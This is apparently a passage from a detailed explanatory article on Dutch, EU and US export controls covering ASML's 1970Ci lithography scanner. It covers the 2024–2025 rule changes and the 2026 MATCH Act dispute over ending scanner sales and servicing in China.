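BIS narrowed the gap a few months later. A December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) reorganised the equipment codes, and the 1970Ci's band is now 3B993.f.1. The current regulations also have a zero de minimis rule, section 734.4(a)(9). It applies to equipment in this band that contains a listed American chip if the equipment is going to a Chinese facility for use in producing advanced logic or DRAM, or if the buyer is one of certain companies on the Entity List. A companion provision, section 734.9(e)(3), covers machines containing a chip made anywhere in the world with specified American technology, which probably includes almost any modern scanner. Neither provision has an exception for a country that lists the machine.

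However, a machine can fall under US law without needing a licence. Section 744.11 sets the licence requirements for these cases and includes exclusions. Read alone, the new provisions would also cover a new 1970Ci leaving the Netherlands. But BIS kept the older exception and added the Netherlands to its footnote, which would make little sense if BIS meant to take back licensing of new Dutch exports. The new provisions probably matter most for machines that third parties resell.

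The Netherlands also controls these sales indirectly. The buyer of a used scanner has to install, calibrate and maintain it, and any specially designed parts, software or technology supplied from the Netherlands for this work need a Dutch licence. This control is effective only while the buyer depends on ASML. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes how Chinese fabs are upgrading their older scanners and how hard it is to tell an ordinary replacement from a part that improves performance, especially when a third party does the work.

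### The amendments of 2025

The next Dutch amendment, the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025), dealt with upgrades of this kind. Klever signed it on 13 January 2025 and it took effect on 1 April, so this time companies had more than two months to prepare.

A new item, 3B801.f.7, covers equipment designed or modified to raise a controlled scanner's output in wafers per hour by at least 1% over any period. For a 1970Ci that processes 250 wafers an hour, that is 2.5 more wafers an hour. A faster scanner lets a fab recover some of the capacity it loses to multiple patterning. The item excludes the scanners themselves, and the list already covered specially designed parts, so it seems to be aimed at add-on equipment that an exporter could argue was not a scanner part.

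The same amendment also controlled some of the tools used with immersion scanners, including software that calculates mask patterns for DUV lithography and equipment that measures overlay on production wafers to within 0.5 nm, if it also has certain other features. A Chinese fab that already owned a 1970Ci would want both for multiple patterning.

In September 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The update took effect on 15 November and included immersion scanners with a DCO of 1.50 nm or less, under the code 3B501.f.1.b. The Dutch government removed these scanners from its national list through *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2025), which it published on 24 November and backdated to the 15th. Dutch Customs replaced existing licences for them with licences under EU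 law.

Item 3B801.f.6, which covers the 1970Ci, stayed on the Dutch list with its software and technology items, and licensing for the scanner continued unchanged. Every EU country now requires a licence to export an NXT:2000i, but the requirement for a 1970Ci comes from the Dutch list.

The split makes no practical difference for new machines, because ASML exports them from the Netherlands, but it could matter for used ones. The Dutch order does not cover transfers within the EU, so a chipmaker in Germany can buy a 1970Ci without a Dutch export licence. If it later sells the machine from Germany to China, the Dutch order does not apply, because it covers only exports from the Netherlands, and the common list does not require a licence. Any control would have to come from German rules or other provisions of EU or American law.

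The Dutch government appears not to have changed the 1970Ci's listing again by late November 2026. The American exception was still in place in August 2026, and the bill that Sjoerdsma opposed had not become law.

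## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over ending sales and servicing in China

Throughout 2025, ASML could still sell the 1970Ci to many Chinese fabs and service the machines already there if the Dutch government granted licences. On 2 April 2026, members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would end nearly all sales and servicing of the 1970Ci and every other immersion scanner in China. Its supporters pointed to the AI chips that Chinese fabs were making with these machines.

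### What Chinese fabs have made

The phone processor that Huawei released in 2023 showed that SMIC could make 7 nm-class chips with immersion scanners and multiple patterning, and AI processors followed. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), published by the Dutch technology site IO+ and based on reporting by the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, says the same technique lets Huawei produce its Ascend chips, which are central to China's progress in AI. Chinese chipmakers were still trying to push multiple patterning further in June 2026, according to Liu's *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (2026).

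There is little public evidence on yield and cost. IO+ reports that the process costs more and yields less than production on newer equipment, but gives no figures. Production has continued despite low yields. Chinese buyers cannot import Nvidia's best chips, so they have reason to pay prices that other customers would refuse.

None of these accounts names the scanner models involved, and no public source appears to place a 1970Ci in SMIC's 7 nm production. The argument that one could be used there is based on the machine's capabilities. Chipmakers elsewhere used it in volume for 10 nm chips, and ASML offered an upgrade to the level of the 1980Di, which the company marketed for 7 nm and 5 nm production.

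### The installed fleet

IO+ puts the number of DUV machines working in Chinese fabs at more than 300. A pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years in the industry estimates that there are 350 immersion scanners, worth over $25 billion (@lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*). The figures are close enough that they could describe the same fleet, but neither source gives a method or a breakdown by model. There appears to be no public count of 1970Cis in China.

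Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. ASML had told Chinese customers not to expect the NXT:2000i or later models after the start of 2024, so the immersion scanners among those purchases were probably mostly 1980Dis, 1970Cis and 1965Cis.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The bill's full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House with members of both parties, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP. A Senate version followed on 13 April.

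The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days from enactment to list the equipment and the Chinese facilities it covers. Meanwhile, the departments would try to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt matching controls. Within 150 days of enactment, they would have to certify to Congress that all of these countries had done so, or name the ones that had not.

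The United States would then extend its own jurisdiction to equipment from the countries it had named. The bill covers any product with more than zero American content, and any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. A 1970Ci with a Cymer laser meets the first condition. The Dutch listing of the machine would no longer exempt new exports from American licensing unless the Dutch government also refused the licences. If it later refused them, the United States could lift its own controls, but would have to reimpose them if the Dutch relaxed theirs.

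The first of two sets of restrictions would cover equipment throughout China, and the House bill includes all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The 0.1 nm that keeps the 1965Ci outside the current American controls would no longer matter. The type of chip would not matter either, because the ban covers tools for "advanced and legacy chips", according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office.

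The other restrictions would bar exports of anything under the extended American jurisdiction to particular facilities, namely advanced Chinese fabs, any fab of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Chinese makers of chip equipment. ASML could therefore lose sales of its older dry scanners to these companies too.

Both sets of restrictions cover servicing, which the bill defines to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether done in the fab or remotely. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own and operate would be exempt from the countrywide controls as long as their ownership does not change.

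### How the versions differ

For the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session on 22 April, Baumgartner offered a softer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that the committee advanced the bill that day. The table compares the substitute with the original House bill and with the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

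| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| New scanners and parts | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, no explicit policy of denial |
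| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years |

*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the House and Senate versions as identical in substance. That is roughly true of the two bills as introduced, but not of the substitute.

The substitute is unclear about whether servicing would face a presumption of denial. It defines countrywide controls as a presumption of denial for exports but only a licence requirement for servicing. Another clause, directly after one about the presumption of denial, would have officials certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase could mean that the presumption applies to servicing too, or only that the United States and its allies should treat applications alike.

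The substitute covers as broad a range of scanners as the original. It no longer names immersion machines, but it includes equipment that meets entry 3B993.f.1 of the American control list, the 1970Ci's entry, and leaves out the paragraph that sets the overlay band. Equipment then only has to meet the resolution test, which every ASML immersion scanner does.

### What would change for a 1970Ci already in China

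No version would require a Chinese fab to switch off its scanners. The effect on an installed 1970Ci would depend on who owns the fab and what it makes.

ASML can now maintain the machine in Chinese-owned older-generation fabs under Dutch licences. Either bill, as introduced, would bar ASML from supplying these fabs with parts or updates, or sending engineers to them. This would be the largest change, because American law now places few restrictions on such fabs.

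SMIC's advanced logic fabs already cannot expect to receive American parts, and the bills would also keep out ASML's own staff and Dutch-made parts. A 1970Ci in an existing foreign-owned fab could still receive parts and service.

Under the House substitute, ASML might get a licence to repair a scanner in a Chinese fab but not to ship the part needed for the repair. The practical difference between the versions may be smaller than it appears in the table. Engineers could still recalibrate a machine or update its software, which matters a good deal for a scanner that depends on nanometre accuracy.

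### How long a scanner would run without ASML

According to ChinaTalk, ASML keeps full-time staff at fabs to carry out preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and swap parts. The laser is one of the parts that wear out, and replacing it takes at least one ASML engineer. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the affected tools would stop working within a year if servicing ended.

Without servicing, a scanner would probably lose accuracy before it stopped working, because its overlay depends on calibration. By the rough 7% rule for double patterning, an overlay error of 2 nm allows gaps of 29 nm. If the error grew to 2.8 nm, the smallest gap would be 40 nm, which a single exposure can print anyway, so the second exposure would have no benefit. A drift of less than a nanometre could therefore make the machine useless for this kind of double patterning but leave it suitable for older chips.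 Self-aligned patterning would tolerate more drift. There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly an unserviced 1970Ci drifts.

ChinaTalk also gives reasons to doubt that the fabs would stop within a year. ASML hires most of its field engineers for China locally, and if the company left, they could stay and work for the fabs at higher pay. A few specialised jobs, though, depend on people sent from the Netherlands or elsewhere. Chinese fabs have also been upgrading their older scanners with help from third parties, so some of the skill already exists outside ASML.

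Parts would be harder to replace than people. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply light sources, and unauthorised vendors sell copies of parts whose designs have leaked. ChinaTalk considers it unclear whether Cymer and its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers. As written, the bills would almost certainly stop Cymer, because they cover components as well as whole machines and Cymer's components are American. Whether Gigaphoton could continue would depend on Japanese controls, or on the United States extending its own. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do no more than the minimum on enforcement.

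The grace period would also give Chinese fabs time to buy spare parts. Allies would have 150 to 240 days to act, or up to 300 with the extension in the substitute. Under the bills, an extension would require officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling of equipment.

The one-year estimate therefore looks like a guess about the worst case. A fab with several 1970Cis could strip one for parts to keep the others running, and could move a machine that had lost accuracy to less demanding layers. But according to ChinaTalk, if ASML's scanners did become inoperable, Chinese advanced chipmaking might not recover for some years, because China has no equivalent machine to replace them.

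### The case for a ban and the replies

Supporters see this lack of a substitute as the reason for the bill. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, presents the bill as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. The group calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain", as quoted by IO+. Chinese companies already make etching and deposition tools at or near the standard that advanced chips require, but not scanners.

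Supporters also argue that the current rules are unfair to American companies. Toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research cannot service their machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. According to ChinaTalk, servicing in China can bring in as much as 25% of a company's income. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), published by the Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign-policy group, goes further and says that Dutch and Japanese companies do not face the restrictions on selling to China that American ones do. This overstates the gap for the 1970Ci, which has needed a Dutch licence since 2024. The stronger complaint is that the Dutch government can grant licences in cases where BIS would presume denial.

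Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told reporters in October 2026 that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* (Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). This is plausible, though ASML has an interest in saying so. A fab that can buy and maintain ASML scanners has little reason to struggle with a worse domestic one, and without customers, Chinese toolmakers cannot learn from the problems that fabs have with their machines.

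Moolenaar thinks China will do this whatever the United States decides. He told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that "Beijing will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and would eventually push ASML out of the market. He and Dassen agree that China wants its own scanners but disagree on how much a ban would speed up their development. Forecasts of when those scanners will arrive vary widely. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told *Global Times* that domestic lithography equipment would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. The engineer @lithos_graphein considers even 2030 far too early, pointing out that Nikon builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still cannot get them into advanced fabs.

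If Xiang is right, Chinese substitutes might begin to weaken a ban that took effect in mid-2027 after only a year or so. If @lithos_graphein is right, a ban would hurt China for longer but would also be less necessary, because China would remain dependent on ASML and the chips it can make would fall further behind.

@lithos_graphein's main objection is that if ASML stopped servicing its scanners in China, a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, could service them and reverse-engineer them part by part. The engineer considers the data the machines generate even more valuable than the hardware. The fabs cannot see this data, which ASML uses to improve each new model. A company that gained access to it could learn how ASML develops scanners as well as how it builds them.

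A Chinese fab could take a scanner apart today, but the risk of losing ASML's support for its other machines presumably deters it. A servicing ban would remove that deterrent. The argument is strong on this point but weaker on how much a copyist would gain. @lithos_graphein also maintains that lithography has no shortcuts and that Chinese attempts have failed for nearly two decades, which suggests that dismantling scanners would not quickly lead to new ones. The argument therefore depends heavily on the machine data, whose value only ASML can judge well.

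### ASML's business, the Netherlands and Beijing

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. IO+ reports that estimates of the service revenue at risk usually range from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. The second figure is much larger because the bill covers more than servicing. Neither figure is specific to the 1970Ci or to immersion scanners.

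The Dutch government objects mainly to the loss of control over its own exports. Trade Minister Sjoerdsma and Prime Minister Jetten promised to do "everything in their power" to have the bill scrapped, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. But ChinaTalk also notes that Washington has been negotiating with The Hague and Tokyo for years, so the MATCH Act would not come as a surprise. The pipeline also affected Europe's energy supply, while the scanners matter mainly to particular companies.

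In August 2026, CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026) reported that American officials were using the prospect of the bill becoming law to press the Netherlands for a nearly complete ban on sales and servicing. The Russian report was based on Dutch news coverage.

As a countermeasure, China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML had a contract to service a 1970Ci in Shanghai and the United States prohibited the work, the company would have to break either American or Chinese law. Observers also expect Beijing to further limit exports of critical raw materials. In July, Beijing denounced the American plans as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply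 chains*).

### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. On 15 July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Banks's office, said that an amendment to the Senate's version of the bill would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips.

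Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval leaders needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill.

IO+ reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the MATCH Act was too broad and needed changes. He said it might slip to 2027 if Congress could not make them in time, but he still expected enough political support for continued restrictions on China. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill.

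As of 8 December the act was not law, and its wording was not settled. @lithos_graphein wrote in late November that the Senate version would cut off servicing, while the House substitute allows for licences. If the president signed the act on 31 December, the bills as introduced would give the Netherlands until 30 May 2027 to match American controls, and the substitute would give it until 28 August 2027.
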